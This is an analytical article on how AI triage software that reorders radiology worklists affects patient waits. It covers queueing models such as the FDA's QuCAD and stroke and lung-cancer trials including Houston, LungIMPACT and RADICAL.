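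Because the positive predictive value is 50%, half of the time gained goes to patients flagged in error, who do not benefit from it. Almost all of the added waiting falls on patients without the disease. If none of them has another urgent condition, 8.4 extra minutes each is a small delay compared with the benefit of reading 90 emergencies 38 minutes sooner. The case for reordering depends on that assumption, because the model includes only one disease.

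Reordering the worklist leaves the overall average wait unchanged only if flagged and unflagged cases take equally long to read. Suppose that a 20-minute case and a 5-minute case are both waiting. If the radiologist reads the long one first, the average wait is 10 minutes; if the short one goes first, it is 2.5. A scan with a serious finding may well take longer, since the radiologist has to describe it and phone the doctor. If so, reading flagged scans first raises the average wait across the whole list. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024) found in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* that diseased patients save more time when scans without the disease take longer to read than scans with it, because each one they move ahead of would have delayed them longer.

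### If the radiologist finishes the case in hand

Thompson and colleagues assume that radiologists interrupt the scan they are reading whenever the device flags another. They acknowledge that few radiologists would do this, and explain that the assumption gives the device its largest possible benefit. The alternative, in which radiologists finish the current scan first, is just as easy to calculate.

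When a flagged scan arrives, the radiologist is busy with probability r and needs another S minutes on average to finish the current case. This adds an average of r × S, or 8 minutes, to the flagged wait, on top of the wait for any flagged cases already ahead. The average flagged wait becomes r × S/(1 − f), or 9.3 minutes, and the average unflagged wait becomes r × S/((1 − f)(1 − r)), or 46.7 minutes. Patients with the disease gain 26.9 minutes on average instead of 33.6, and a missed case waits 6.7 minutes longer on average instead of 8.4. The average wait across all patients is still 40 minutes.

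In this model, finishing the current case before reading a flagged one, rather than interrupting it, multiplies every gain and loss by r. This reduces the gain for patients with the disease by a fifth at r = 0.8 and by half at r = 0.5, so the proportional reduction is largest in departments where the software provides little benefit anyway. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, found the same pattern in simulations. Interrupting gave 1.25 times the benefit of finishing first at r = 0.8, and the two benefits converged as the list approached saturation.

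### How many scans to flag

The formulas also give a simple rule for who gains. Let p be the share of all scans that the software flags, and q the share that it flags within some group of patients. If flagged cases interrupt reading, the average gain for that group is

S × r × (q − p)/((1 − r)(1 − f)).

A group of patients gains time on average if the software flags its scans more often than scans on the list as a whole, and waits longer if the software flags them less often. For patients with the disease, the probability of being flagged is the software's sensitivity. If the software flagged scans at random, every group would have the same probability of being flagged, and the average gain would be zero for each group.

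This explains why the benefit first rises and then falls as the threshold is lowered. When the threshold is very high, the software flags nothing and the radiologist reads scans in order of arrival. As the threshold is lowered, most of the newly flagged scans show the disease at first, so q rises faster than p. Later, most are false alarms, and p catches up. When the software flags every scan, the radiologist again reads them in order of arrival.

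To put numbers on this, take software that can operate at 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and assume a standard bell-curve model for how its scores overlap between patients with and without the disease. With the same list as before, at r = 0.8, the results in minutes are:

| False alarms among scans without the disease | Sensitivity | Average gain for the diseased | Delay for each unflagged patient |
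|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59% | 22.2 | 2.9 |
| 5% | 82% | 30.9 | 5.7 |
| 10% | 90% | 33.6 | 8.4 |
| 20% | 96% | 35.0 | 14.2 |
| 50% | 99% | 31.8 | 39.2 |
| 80% | almost 100% | 20.9 | 95.3 |

The time saved for patients with the disease hardly changes as the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 50%, because a list moves quickly even with only half of its traffic removed. Over the same range, the delay for unflagged patients more than quadruples. A threshold chosen only to benefit patients with the disease would have a false-alarm rate near 20%. Compared with a rate of 10%, this saves those patients 1.4 more minutes on average, but unflagged patients, including those whose disease the software still misses, wait nearly six minutes longer.

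QuCAD's main measure is the wait of patients with the disease. The FDA's tool sheet, *QuCAD*, presents the software as a way to provide the evidence of "effective triage" that the special controls require, and suggests that developers use the time saved to choose their threshold. Thompson and colleagues note that one can define the same measure for patients without the disease, and the program calculates waits for both groups. A developer who looks only at the time saved could easily pick a threshold that adds far more waiting time for patients without the disease than it saves for those with it.

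### What QuCAD adds to the basic model

QuCAD handles several radiologists, different reading times for scans with and without the disease, and urgent requests that go ahead of everything else. It calculates average waits with a more elaborate version of the same theory. It also simulates thousands of patients, sending each one through a department with the triage device and one without it, and compares the waits.

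In the 2024 paper, Thompson and colleagues collected the published accuracy of 82 cleared devices, which averaged 95% sensitivity and 89% specificity. For one radiologist at r = 0.8, with 10-minute readings and a 10% prevalence, their plot shows an average gain of about 36 minutes, which matches the formula above. The paper's text gives the gain as "about an hour", which can't be right because the average wait without the device is only 40 minutes.

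They also found that urgent requests make little difference to the gain, even when these are half of all cases. They expect other complications, such as radiologists working faster when the list is long, to cancel out in the same way because these occur with and without the software. This is only partly convincing, because a radiologist who speeds up keeps the list shorter, which leaves the software less time to save.

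Thompson and colleagues also convert the minutes saved into stroke outcomes. They cite an analysis of thrombectomy trials in which 3.9% of patients ended up with less disability for every 15 minutes sooner that treatment started. They extrapolate this linearly, so that a gain of about 40 minutes corresponds to roughly 11% more patients with less disability. Like the estimate that the FDA cited for ContaCT, this assumes that treatment starts sooner by the full time saved. It also relies on a model of the reading queue, although stroke is the emergency in which a phone alert is most likely to bypass that queue.

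Real worklists also differ from the model because they include many examinations of types the device never analyses. When Thompson and colleagues later compared QuCAD's predictions with records from the Chicago hospital, they counted these examinations as correctly unflagged. This works for predicting how soon flagged cases get read, but it also treats every chest X-ray in the queue as if it showed nothing urgent.

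### Why a second radiologist can make the software redundant

Suppose the department in the example adds a second radiologist to the same list, while scans arrive at the same rate as before. Each radiologist is now busy 40% of the time. The average wait when two radiologists share a list is S × r²/(1 − r²), where r is the load on each, which gives 1.9 minutes without any software. With one radiologist and the software, patients with the disease waited 6.4 minutes on average, and those the software missed waited 48.4 minutes. Adding a second radiologist instead shortens the average wait for both groups, and for unflagged patients without the disease. Only patients flagged in error did slightly better with the software, waiting 1.7 minutes.

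Adding the software to this department would save patients with the disease another 1.6 minutes on average. The device is as accurate as before, but patients now have almost no wait for it to shorten. A trial in a well-staffed department could therefore find no benefit from a device that would save half an hour in the same hospital on a night with one radiologist.

Sharing a list shortens waits even if the number of scans grows with the number of radiologists. With two radiologists and twice as many scans, each radiologist is again busy 80% of the time, but the average wait is 17.8 minutes instead of 40, because a scan waits only when both are busy. The gain from the software falls from 33.6 minutes to 15.4. *Evaluation of Computed-Aided Triage (CADt) Devices Using Queueing Theory*, a poster by Thompson, Samuelson and colleagues on an early version of the model, compared one, two and three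 radiologists and found that a device helps most in a busy, short-staffed department.

A radiologist costs far more than a software subscription, and many hospitals can't find one to hire. But before buying a device, a hospital needs to know how long its scans wait now and at what times of day.

### Several diseases and several devices

In the one-disease model, the patients who wait longer are healthy, except for the few whom the software misses. On a real list, they can also include patients with other emergencies. The FDA listed the risk to deprioritised patients when it created the device class, but in 2025 Mastrianni and colleagues, who work at the FDA, wrote that they knew of no earlier work that quantified it. Their program, multi-QuCAD, simulates a list with several diseases and devices.

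Mastrianni and colleagues' main example is a list of brain scans. CT angiograms make up 30% of the list, and 12.5% of those show a blocked large artery (LVO). The other 70% are head CTs without contrast. Of these, 21% show a subdural haemorrhage (bleeding between the brain and its outer covering) and 5.3% show a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding into the fluid-filled space around the brain, often from a burst aneurysm). For the simulation, they ranked LVO as the most urgent, followed by subarachnoid haemorrhage and then subdural haemorrhage.

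One queueing model first included patients with large vessel occlusion (LVO) or subdural haemorrhage, and a device that detected only LVO. LVO patients were seen sooner and subdural patients waited longer, though the added wait was always smaller than the time LVO patients gained. The gain peaked when the device raised false alarms on about 20% of the angiograms without an LVO, and at that point subdural patients waited less than 15 minutes longer. At higher false-alarm rates, the gain fell and the subdural delay grew to about 50 minutes. Adding a device for subdural haemorrhage saved time for both groups.

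A hospital with two devices has to decide how to order the flagged cases. Under simple priority, all flagged cases go to the front and the radiologist reads them in order of arrival, whichever device flagged them. Under ranked priority, the radiologist reads scans flagged for LVO before scans flagged for subdural haemorrhage. Ranking shortened the wait for LVO patients and slightly lengthened it for subdural patients.

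Mastrianni and colleagues then added the subarachnoid patients, who had no device of their own, and these patients waited considerably longer than they would have without any software. The rule from the basic model explains why. The device for subdural haemorrhage analyses their scans but isn't designed to detect their condition, so it flags them only by mistake, about 6.6% of the time. With the accuracy figures used in the study, the two devices together flag about 23% of the whole list. Subarachnoid patients are therefore much less likely than the average patient to move up, and they wait longer because flagged patients move ahead of them.

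Entering the inputs of the study into the formulas above, with r = 0.8 and interruptions allowed, gives these average changes:

| Average change in wait, in minutes | Simple priority | Ranked priority |
|---|---|---|
| LVO (has a device) | −102 | −107 |
| Subdural haemorrhage (has a device) | −104 | −102 |
| Subarachnoid haemorrhage (no device) | +24 | +24 |

The patients ranked second in urgency end up behind the patients ranked third. Ranking the flagged cases changes the order only among those cases, so it doesn't help the second-ranked patients, who have no flag. Most of their delay comes from the subdural device. With the LVO device alone, their delay would be about 7 minutes.

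Oddly, when Mastrianni and colleagues loosened the subdural device's threshold far enough in the simulation, the subarachnoid patients began to gain time because the device was flagging so many of their scans by mistake. A hospital could hardly rely on this effect, but it fits the rule that patients gain time when the software flags their scans, whatever the reason.

### How far to trust these delays

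Several of the model's assumptions make the delays larger. Mastrianni and colleagues used a single radiologist to find the largest possible gains and losses. They also set every reading at 30 minutes, so the average wait without software is two hours at r = 0.8. Because all times in the model are proportional to the reading time, 10-minute readings would reduce the subarachnoid delay from 24 minutes to 8.

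Bleeds are also very common on this list. They appear on more than a quarter of the non-contrast head CTs, whereas only 8% of head scans in the Italian emergency department had any urgent brain finding. If 5% of these CTs showed a subdural haemorrhage instead of 21%, the subdural device would flag fewer scans, and the delay for subarachnoid haemorrhages would fall from 24 minutes to about 9.

The choice of subarachnoid haemorrhage as the condition that waits longer is also somewhat artificial. FDA summaries don't give device accuracy for subdural haemorrhage separately, so Mastrianni and colleagues used the average for devices that detect intracranial haemorrhage in general, which are meant to flag subarachnoid bleeds as well. A better example would be an urgent condition that none of the hospital's devices is designed to detect, and every hospital sees some conditions like that.

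Nobody has yet checked multi-QuCAD against a real department. This would require a hospital to record every condition on its list and when a radiologist opened each case, data that Mastrianni and colleagues say they couldn't obtain. The FDA added the program to its *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* in May 2026, for use by developers and clinicians. According to the entry, simulations and formulas agreed in four scenarios, the largest with nine diseases and four devices. This is good evidence that the program calculates correctly, but the simulations and formulas share the same assumptions, so their agreement can't show that a real list behaves this way.

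The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Unless radiologists read faster, shortening the wait for some patients must lengthen it for others, and those who wait longer will be the patients whom the software rarely or never flags.

### A simulation that found little delay

Baruah and Rathore (2026) report a more reassuring result in *Translating Classifier Scores into Clinical Impact*. They trained software on a public set of head CTs to estimate the probability of intracranial haemorrhage (ICH), and adjusted its scores to make them realistic probabilities. They then simulated a list in which the radiologist reads the scans with the highest probability first. Scans with a haemorrhage had a substantially shorter median wait, with "minimal delay to non-ICH studies". The size of the benefit depended on workload, staffing, prevalence and the quality of the scores.

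This doesn't contradict the FDA model. In the worked example, patients with the disease gain 33.6 minutes on average, while the 900 without it lose only 3.7, because there are nine times as many of them and some move up through false alarms. One could fairly call that delay minimal. But the ten patients whose disease the device missed each wait 8.4 minutes longer, and neither average shows them separately.

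The more important difference is in how the studies group patients without a haemorrhage. Baruah and Rathore divided head CTs into those with a haemorrhage and those without, so a patient with a different emergency belongs to the large second group, where a small average delay looks harmless. Mastrianni and colleagues separated out one such emergency. Whether a delay of a few minutes matters depends on which patients are delayed, and an average over everyone without a haemorrhage doesn't show that.

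Ordering scans by probability may also have an advantage over a yes-or-no flag. A sorted list puts a doubtful scan ahead of clearly normal ones, even if its score is just below the threshold for a flag. This should shorten the wait for many of the cases that a flagging device would narrowly miss, though it doesn't help when the software gives a bleed a very low score.

DI Europe's *AI-Driven Triage Shortens CT Delays for Urgent Emergency Cases* reports a similar conclusion from a Stanford simulation of the queue for CT imaging. The model achieved 80 to 87% of the benefit of perfect predictions, again with minimal disruption to less urgent patients. The team has not tested the model in a working hospital.

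### The longest waits

All the figures so far are averages, which can obscure very long waits for individual patients. In a 2020 simulation of chest X-rays in Hamburg, which predates the FDA's published models, Baltruschat and colleagues examined the longest waits as well as the typical ones. They simulated about a million X-rays over 11,000 days, using arrival and reporting rates measured at their hospital. Their software checked each X-ray for eight findings and sorted the worklist by the most urgent one detected in each.

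The results below are turnaround times in minutes, with the average first and the longest second. Pleural effusion is fluid around the lung, and atelectasis is a partial collapse of lung tissue.

| | Order of arrival | Sorted by software | Sorted, with a waiting limit | Sorted by perfect software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 80.1 / 890 | 35.6 / 1,178 | 38.5 / 979 | 30.3 / 320 |
| Pleural effusion | 80.5 / 932 | 54.6 / 2,144 | 53.2 / 1,357 | 45.4 / 1,016 |
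| Atelectasis | 80.4 / 906 | 61.7 / 1,958 | 61.1 / 1,357 | 51.4 / 1,361 |
| Normal X-ray | 80.2 / 940 | 113.9 / 2,093 | 114.4 / 1,412 | 131.5 / 2,087 |

Sorting more than halved the average turnaround for a collapsed lung, but the longest turnaround rose from just under 15 hours to almost 20. The software missed 18% of collapsed lungs at this setting. Unless the software detected something else on the same X-ray, a missed case went to the end of the list, and newly flagged cases kept going ahead of it.

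Baltruschat and colleagues also tried a more sensitive setting, which missed only 5% of each finding. The longest turnaround for a collapsed lung became even longer, at 1,293 minutes. Fewer patients ended up at the back of the list, but the extra false alarms put more cases ahead of those who did.

A limit on waiting worked better. Once an X-ray had been on the list for a set time, it moved to the front, regardless of the software's result. This cut the longest turnaround for a collapsed lung to 979 minutes and added only three minutes to the average. Baltruschat and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the limit solves the problem of missed cases, because the longest turnaround was still an hour and a half longer than when X-rays were read in order of arrival. For a pleural effusion, it was seven hours longer. These figures are also single worst cases out of many thousands,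 so their exact values depend partly on chance. The share of patients who waited more than a set time, such as four hours, would be a better guide for a hospital.

Patients can wait a long time because their condition is ranked low, as well as because the software missed it. Even with perfect software, the longest turnaround for atelectasis rose from 906 to 1,361 minutes, because the radiologists had ranked it below four other findings and any X-ray showing one of those was read first. Better software can shorten the wait for patients it would otherwise have missed, but it can't help patients whose condition has a low rank.

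A waiting limit helps both groups, since it doesn't depend on what the software detects. But it can't be very short. Baltruschat and colleagues point out that with too low a limit, every X-ray ends up with the highest priority, and the sorting is lost. The same would happen with a reasonable limit during a backlog so long that most cases reach it, and backlogs are when missed patients wait longest.

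## Controlled trials of stroke alerts and prioritised reading lists

Controlled trials can test whether real hospitals see the time savings that queueing models predict. Researchers randomly choose which scans, days or hospitals get the software. The choice between randomising scans, days or hospitals matters because patients who share a worklist affect each other's waits.

### Hiding half the flags

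*A Prospective Randomized Clinical Trial for Measuring Radiology Study Reporting Time* (Wismüller and Stockmaster, 2020) randomised individual scans. Over 14 days at a hospital in Rochester, New York, Aidoc's software checked 620 head CTs for intracranial haemorrhage and classified 122 as positive. A computer decided at random whether the radiologists' worklist would show the flag. Radiologists who saw no flag couldn't tell whether the software had found nothing, had not analysed the scan, or had found a bleed but had its flag hidden.

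Turnaround averaged 73 minutes for the 66 scans with a visible flag and 132 minutes for the 56 with a hidden one. The difference was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which does not allow for the possibility that flags slow reading. A two-sided test on the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from three minutes slower to two hours faster with visible flags. The standard deviations, 143 and 193 minutes, are larger than the averages, so a few very long waits may account for much of the difference.

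The design also exaggerates the benefit somewhat. Scans with hidden flags shared a list with scans whose flags were visible, which could overtake them, so they may have waited longer than they would have in a hospital without the software. In the queueing model with one radiologist, 10-minute readings and a traffic intensity of 0.8, flagging the same share of scans would produce a gap of about 44 minutes between the two groups' waits, but flagged patients would wait only 39 minutes less than they would without the software.

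Wismüller and Stockmaster gave no reading times for the 498 scans that the software marked negative. Based on the reported sensitivity of 95%, these included five or six missed bleeds.

### Stroke alerts in Houston

Randomising whole hospitals avoids most of this problem. Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023) did this in a trial of Viz.ai's stroke alert at four stroke centres in the Houston area, published as *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*. They were reluctant to randomise individual patients because doctors treating a stroke would not have known whether to expect an alert.

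The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every hospital starts without the software and the hospitals switch over one at a time. Each hospital can be compared with itself before the switch, and those still waiting show whether treatment is getting faster even without the software. The first hospital switched after four months, and another followed every six weeks. The order was random, except that the academic centre went last because it had many trainees to prepare.

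The trial included 243 patients who arrived through the emergency department in 2021 or early 2022 and had a thrombectomy. It left out patients transferred from other hospitals, whose doctors had usually decided on thrombectomy before the transfer.

| | Before the switch (140 patients) | After (103 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival to groin puncture, median | 100 min | 88 min |
| Start of CT to start of thrombectomy, median | 85 min | 72 min |
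| Arrival to clot-dissolving drug, median | 30 min | 28 min |
| Independent at 90 days | 32% | 42% |
| Died | 31% | 13% |

After adjustment for age, sex and stroke severity, the time from arrival to groin puncture fell by 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). In a stepped-wedge trial, most patients treated after the software is introduced come late in the study, so any steady improvement in care can look like an effect of the software. When Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues also adjusted for the month, the estimate was almost unchanged at 11.3 minutes, but the interval widened to between 0.5 and 22.1. The software probably sped up treatment, but the size of the gain is quite uncertain.

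Eleven minutes is much less than the 51 minutes by which ContaCT's message preceded the radiologist's call in the premarket test, but the two figures measure different things. The Houston hospitals also had less delay to remove, because every patient with a suspected stroke already had a CT angiogram straight after the first head CT, and a stroke doctor assessed them in person by day and by video at night.

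The trial found no clear difference in disability. The odds of being independent at 90 days were 1.3 times as high after the switch, but the confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 4.0, which is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm. Deaths fell from 44 of 140 patients to 13 of 103. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues had no clear explanation, but noted that fewer of the later patients had a blocked internal carotid artery (13% against 21%) and fewer had a serious bleed after treatment. Neither difference was statistically significant. The later patients also had slightly less brain damage on their first CT.

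### The alert and the app

On the day it switched, each Houston hospital received the automatic alert, a phone viewer for the scans, and a group chat for everyone treating the patient, so the 11 minutes are the combined effect of all three.

The chat probably mattered, because a thrombectomy needs an anaesthetist, a specialist, nurses, a room and someone to move the patient, and a shared conversation lets staff prepare at the same time instead of one after another. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues suggest this as one mechanism. They also suggest that staff may have worked faster because colleagues could now see when each alert had arrived.

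The time to the clot-dissolving drug hardly changed, which counts a little against a general speed-up in stroke care. But it doesn't help separate the effect of the alert from that of the chat. Patients typically had their CT about 15 minutes after arriving and received the drug about 15 minutes later, which left little time for either to have an effect.

Patients whose blockages the software missed could help separate the effect of the alert from that of the chat, since their doctors had only the chat. But the trial reported a single result for all treated patients, whether or not the software had flagged them, and at the miss rate from the premarket test, there would have been only about a dozen missed patients after the switch. A firmer answer would require giving some hospitals the app without the algorithm. The trial also did not follow stroke patients who had no thrombectomy, or anyone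 else waiting for a scan to be read, though this omission matters less for a phone alert than it would for a reordered worklist.

### Turning minutes into health

A trial of this size can't measure a small change in disability, so researchers often estimate it. They multiply the minutes saved by the rate at which outcomes worsen as thrombectomy starts later, which usually comes from earlier trials. For ContaCT, the FDA cited an estimate of 4.2 days of healthy life per minute saved. At that rate, Houston's 11.2 minutes would give each patient about 47 days. In their queueing work, Thompson and colleagues used an estimate that 3.9% of patients have less disability for every 15 minutes saved. At that rate, about three in every hundred Houston patients would have less disability.

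A gain of that size is worthwhile but very hard to detect. If faster treatment raised the share of independent patients from 32% to 35%, a trial would need almost 4,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The lack of a clear effect on disability in Houston is therefore not evidence against the conversion.

The eleven minutes saved can't plausibly explain the fall in deaths. About 19 fewer patients in every hundred died after the switch, but by the same conversion, the time saved would benefit only about three in every hundred, including those with only slightly less disability. Most of the difference must therefore have come from chance, differences between the patients, or some other change in their care.

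The Houston trial measured time to treatment directly, whereas the ContaCT and queueing estimates relied on assumed times. But the rate of benefit per minute saved may not fit the Houston patients. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues point out that it comes from trials with strict limits on age, severity and time since onset, whereas they included nearly everyone who had a thrombectomy after arriving through the emergency department. A quarter of their patients arrived more than eight hours after they were last known to be well, and someone whose brain tissue has survived that long may benefit less from each minute saved. The rate also comes from comparing people who happened to be treated early with people treated late, rather than from assigning delays at random, and the two groups can differ in other ways, such as how obvious their symptoms were.

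Reordering a worklist saves time for some patients by delaying others. If a minute were worth the same to everyone, the health gained and lost would roughly cancel out. The benefit therefore depends on minutes being worth more to the flagged patients, and a calculation that counts only the minutes they gain will always favour the software. There is an estimate of what a minute is worth for strokes, but the delayed patients have many different conditions, most of which have no comparable estimate.

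### LungIMPACT

Woznitza, Smith and colleagues reported the largest trial of a prioritised reading list, LungIMPACT, in March 2026. Their paper, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (2026), analysed 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested at five English hospital trusts. On randomly chosen days, the software qXR, from the Indian company Qure.ai, sent the worklist a notification for every X-ray it classified as abnormal, so that staff could report it at once. On the other days, it sent no notifications.

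In LungIMPACT, reporters could see the software's marks on the images on days with and without prioritisation. The trial therefore isolated the effect of prioritisation, whereas the Houston trial could not isolate the effect of the alert. LungIMPACT does not show whether using the software is better than not using it.

| Median time from X-ray | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
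| To the report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| To an urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| To CT | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. The stage at which doctors found the cancers didn't differ either.

The result for time to diagnosis comes from 558 patients with lung cancer. Its confidence interval ranges from 17% faster to 16% slower, or about a week either way. The trial was designed to detect a gain of ten days. Its result makes a gain that large unlikely, but two or three days is still possible.

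The median of 53 days to CT is hard to interpret because many of those scans had nothing to do with the X-ray. Woznitza and colleagues therefore also compared CTs done within 14 days, and found a median of eight days in both groups. But that comparison misses any CT that prioritisation moved across the 14-day cutoff, in either direction. By the trial's counts, 3.4% of patients X-rayed on prioritised days had a CT within 14 days, compared with 3.0% of those X-rayed on other days, a larger difference than chance would usually produce if patients are treated as independent. This may be a small real effect, but the comparison was not planned, patients X-rayed on the same day are not fully independent, and the number of CTs within 72 hours was almost identical (241 and 236).

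The effect on unflagged patients is less clear, because Woznitza and colleagues did not give separate reporting times for flagged and unflagged X-rays on each type of day. The slowest quarter of all reports took more than 93 hours on prioritised days and more than 99 on ordinary days, so there is no sign that prioritising made the longest waits longer. But X-rays typically waited about two days, so a flagged X-ray from a prioritised day could be read before X-rays left over from an ordinary day. Some of the added waiting would then fall in the comparison group, and the 13-hour difference would overstate the time saved, as in Rochester. Because this bias would have favoured the software, the finding that diagnosis was no faster is more convincing.

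The trial reported time to diagnosis for patients whose cancers the software missed, but only with both kinds of day combined. The software had judged 55 of the 558 X-rays normal. Among these patients, diagnosis took a median of 50 days when the radiologist or reporting radiographer saw something abnormal, and 177 days when they did not. The median was 38 days when both the software and the human reader found the X-ray abnormal, though the difference between 38 and 50 days could be due to chance. For another 53 patients, the software marked the X-ray abnormal but the human report called it normal, so an earlier place in the queue would have helped little, and diagnosis took a median of 106 days.

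### Why a faster report may not bring faster care

Thirteen hours is about 1% of the time these patients waited for a diagnosis. Even if every later step had moved forward by the full 13 hours, the trial couldn't have detected the difference. Its designers hoped that an early report would also speed up the later steps. That didn't happen, and Nick Woznitza, the principal investigator, explained why in a news release from UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial: "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next". Someone has to tell the patient, find a CT appointment and a clinic slot, and put the case before a meeting of specialists. Each of these has its own queue, which the software doesn't change, and in England the median wait for a chest CT was 15 days.

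An earlier trial, radioX, changed the next step in care as well as the speed of reporting. Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*, randomised half-day sessions at one London hospital. In some sessions, a radiographer trained to report X-rays did so before the patient left, and offered a same-day CT if the X-ray looked suspicious. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days in those sessions and 63 days in the others.

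radioX did not use the software, and immediate reporting barely sped up the reports, with a median of under an hour compared with one hour without it. Reports came 13 hours sooner in LungIMPACT but diagnosis was no faster, while in radioX they came about an hour sooner and the time to diagnosis halved. This is probably because the patient was still in the building and the radiographer could order the CT. The size of the effect is uncertain because radioX included only 49 cancers at a single hospital, but the contrast suggests that the offer of a CT mattered much more than the speed of the report.

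*CATalyze-AI* (Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026), a before-and-after study of stroke care at two Catalan hospitals, found that doctors requested a transfer sooner after the scan once they had the software, but no sooner after the patient's arrival.

### Glasgow changes the next step as well

The RADICAL trial tested the same qXR software in nine Glasgow hospitals. It was another stepped-wedge trial, with three groups of hospitals starting two months apart. The University of Glasgow's *The RADICAL Study* reports that the team evaluated 87,000 X-rays and still had four papers to finish. It gives no result for the time to CT.

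Interviews from the trial are encouraging but can't replace that result. Steel, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, interviewed 16 staff, most of them twice, and eight patients. Staff and the two patients with lung cancer thought that patients with suspicious X-rays were now getting a CT within days. Some of the six patients with normal X-rays had waited several weeks for their results. Prioritisation would be expected to delay normal X-rays, but without a comparison, nobody can tell whether these patients would have waited just as long before it was introduced.

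If RADICAL does find faster CTs, the software may not be the main reason. Katriona Brooksbank, the health board's regional head of innovation, told an event covered by Futurescot that the hospitals had changed how they arranged CTs at the same time. Instead of writing to the family doctor to suggest a CT, staff phoned the patient, and some patients had the scan that day. LungIMPACT suggests that this change was necessary, but it means that RADICAL will measure the combined effect of the software and the phone calls. The health board had not yet adopted the software at scale, which Brooksbank attributed to infrastructure and organisational problems.

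A larger stepped-wedge trial is planned in Brazil, with cities as the units. Its protocol, *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, concerns software that helps doctors interpret X-rays, so the trial will provide little evidence on reading order.

### A reordered list with drafted reports in Singapore

The most dramatic figures come from Changi General Hospital in Singapore. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026), Sridharan, Png and colleagues had eight radiologists report 1,054 chest X-rays twice. The radiologists first read the X-rays in order of arrival during their live work. At least four weeks later, they reread them from a saved set that software had sorted into critical, urgent, nonurgent and normal. The software also drafted the reports, and the radiologists had to use its drafting tool,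 accepting or rejecting each suggested finding.

The median time to report an opened X-ray fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, and to 12 seconds for normal X-rays. Average turnaround time fell from 876 minutes to 82, but the study measured this from the start of the radiologist's session instead of from the patient's scan, as is usual.

That definition explains much of the drop. During live work, new X-rays keep arriving, and one taken six hours into a session would have a recorded time of at least six hours. In the second session, all the X-rays were ready at the start. Reading speed can't account for the difference. If the radiologists shared the work equally, each had about 132 X-rays, and at two minutes per X-ray they would have finished the average one a little over two hours after starting. The measured average was more than 14 hours, so reading these X-rays can't have taken up most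 of that time.

Every radiologist also did the sessions in the same order, so by the second session they had already reported each X-ray once and spent a month getting used to the new system. Four weeks is probably long enough to forget most chest X-rays, but the gap doesn't remove the difference between live work and a saved set. Having half the radiologists start with the software would have balanced any effect of practice or memory, provided both sessions used the same kind of list.

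Sridharan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of sorting from that of drafting. Reordering alone shouldn't shorten the average wait much, if at all, yet normal X-rays, which the software put last, also improved enormously, from an average of 826 minutes to 88. A better indication of what the sorting did comes from within the second session, where the drafting tool and the saved set were the same for every X-ray:

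| | X-rays | Average time from start of session to report |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 28 | 42 min |
| Urgent | 442 | 79 min |
| Nonurgent | 169 | 83 min |
| Normal | 415 | 88 min |
| All | 1,054 | 82 min |

The wait was about 40 minutes shorter than average for critical X-rays and about six minutes longer than average for normal ones. The queueing models predict this pattern of a large gain for a few patients and a small delay for many, but 28 critical X-rays are too few for a precise estimate.

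The software assigned the categories in that table, so a collapsed lung it missed could be among the X-rays labelled normal. The study did not measure how long such patients waited, or whether reports completed in 12 seconds were as accurate as those that took two minutes. Sridharan and colleagues also warn that a department with fewer radiologists might put off reading the normal and nonurgent X-rays, so those patients would wait longer.

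## Before-and-after studies of reading and treatment times in hospitals

Few hospitals have tested triage software in a trial. Most of the evidence on its use for lung clots and brain bleeds comes from hospitals that compared their own records from before and after they installed it. The results conflict. Radiologists at one cancer centre began opening scans with an unexpected clot five days sooner, while a trauma centre in Melbourne took longer to report brain bleeds after installing the software. Both centres used software from Aidoc, as did most of the other hospitals, so the difference is probably due to how the hospitals work.

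### Chest CTs in Chicago

At the University of Chicago, Thompson and colleagues compared the 23 months before the hospital introduced Aidoc's software for pulmonary embolism (PE) with the 29 months after. Of the 11,252 chest CTs they analysed, 1,683 showed a clot. The times below are for those scans:

| Mean turnaround, in minutes | Before | After | Saved (95% confidence interval) | Saving predicted by QuCAD |
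|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 68.9 | 46.7 | 22.2 (5.9 to 38.6) | 29.6 |
| Off-hours | 44.8 | 42.0 | 2.8 (−11.1 to 16.7) | 2.1 |

During working hours (weekdays from 8 am to 5 pm), part of the saving came from fewer very long waits. The median fell from 35.4 minutes to 22.4, while the slowest 2.5% of scans took more than 425 minutes before and more than 199 after. Outside working hours, the median rose slightly, from 24.7 minutes to 26.0.

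The time saved was 19 minutes greater during working hours than at night and on weekends. This difference is less certain than it appears in the table, since a rough confidence interval runs from −2 to 41 minutes. The difference is probably due to a queue that builds up during the day, when a new examination arrived every 2.2 minutes, but seldom at night or on weekends, when one arrived every 3.2 minutes.

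Thompson and colleagues discarded 5,327 scans, almost a third of the original set, for impossible timestamps. They argue that this hardly affects the comparison because they applied the same rule to both periods. But the rule tends to remove fast reports, since a scan reported within minutes is more likely to have an impossible time. If the software produced more fast reports, the rule would have removed more of them, and the true saving would be larger than measured. Smaller errors in the hand-entered times remain in the data.

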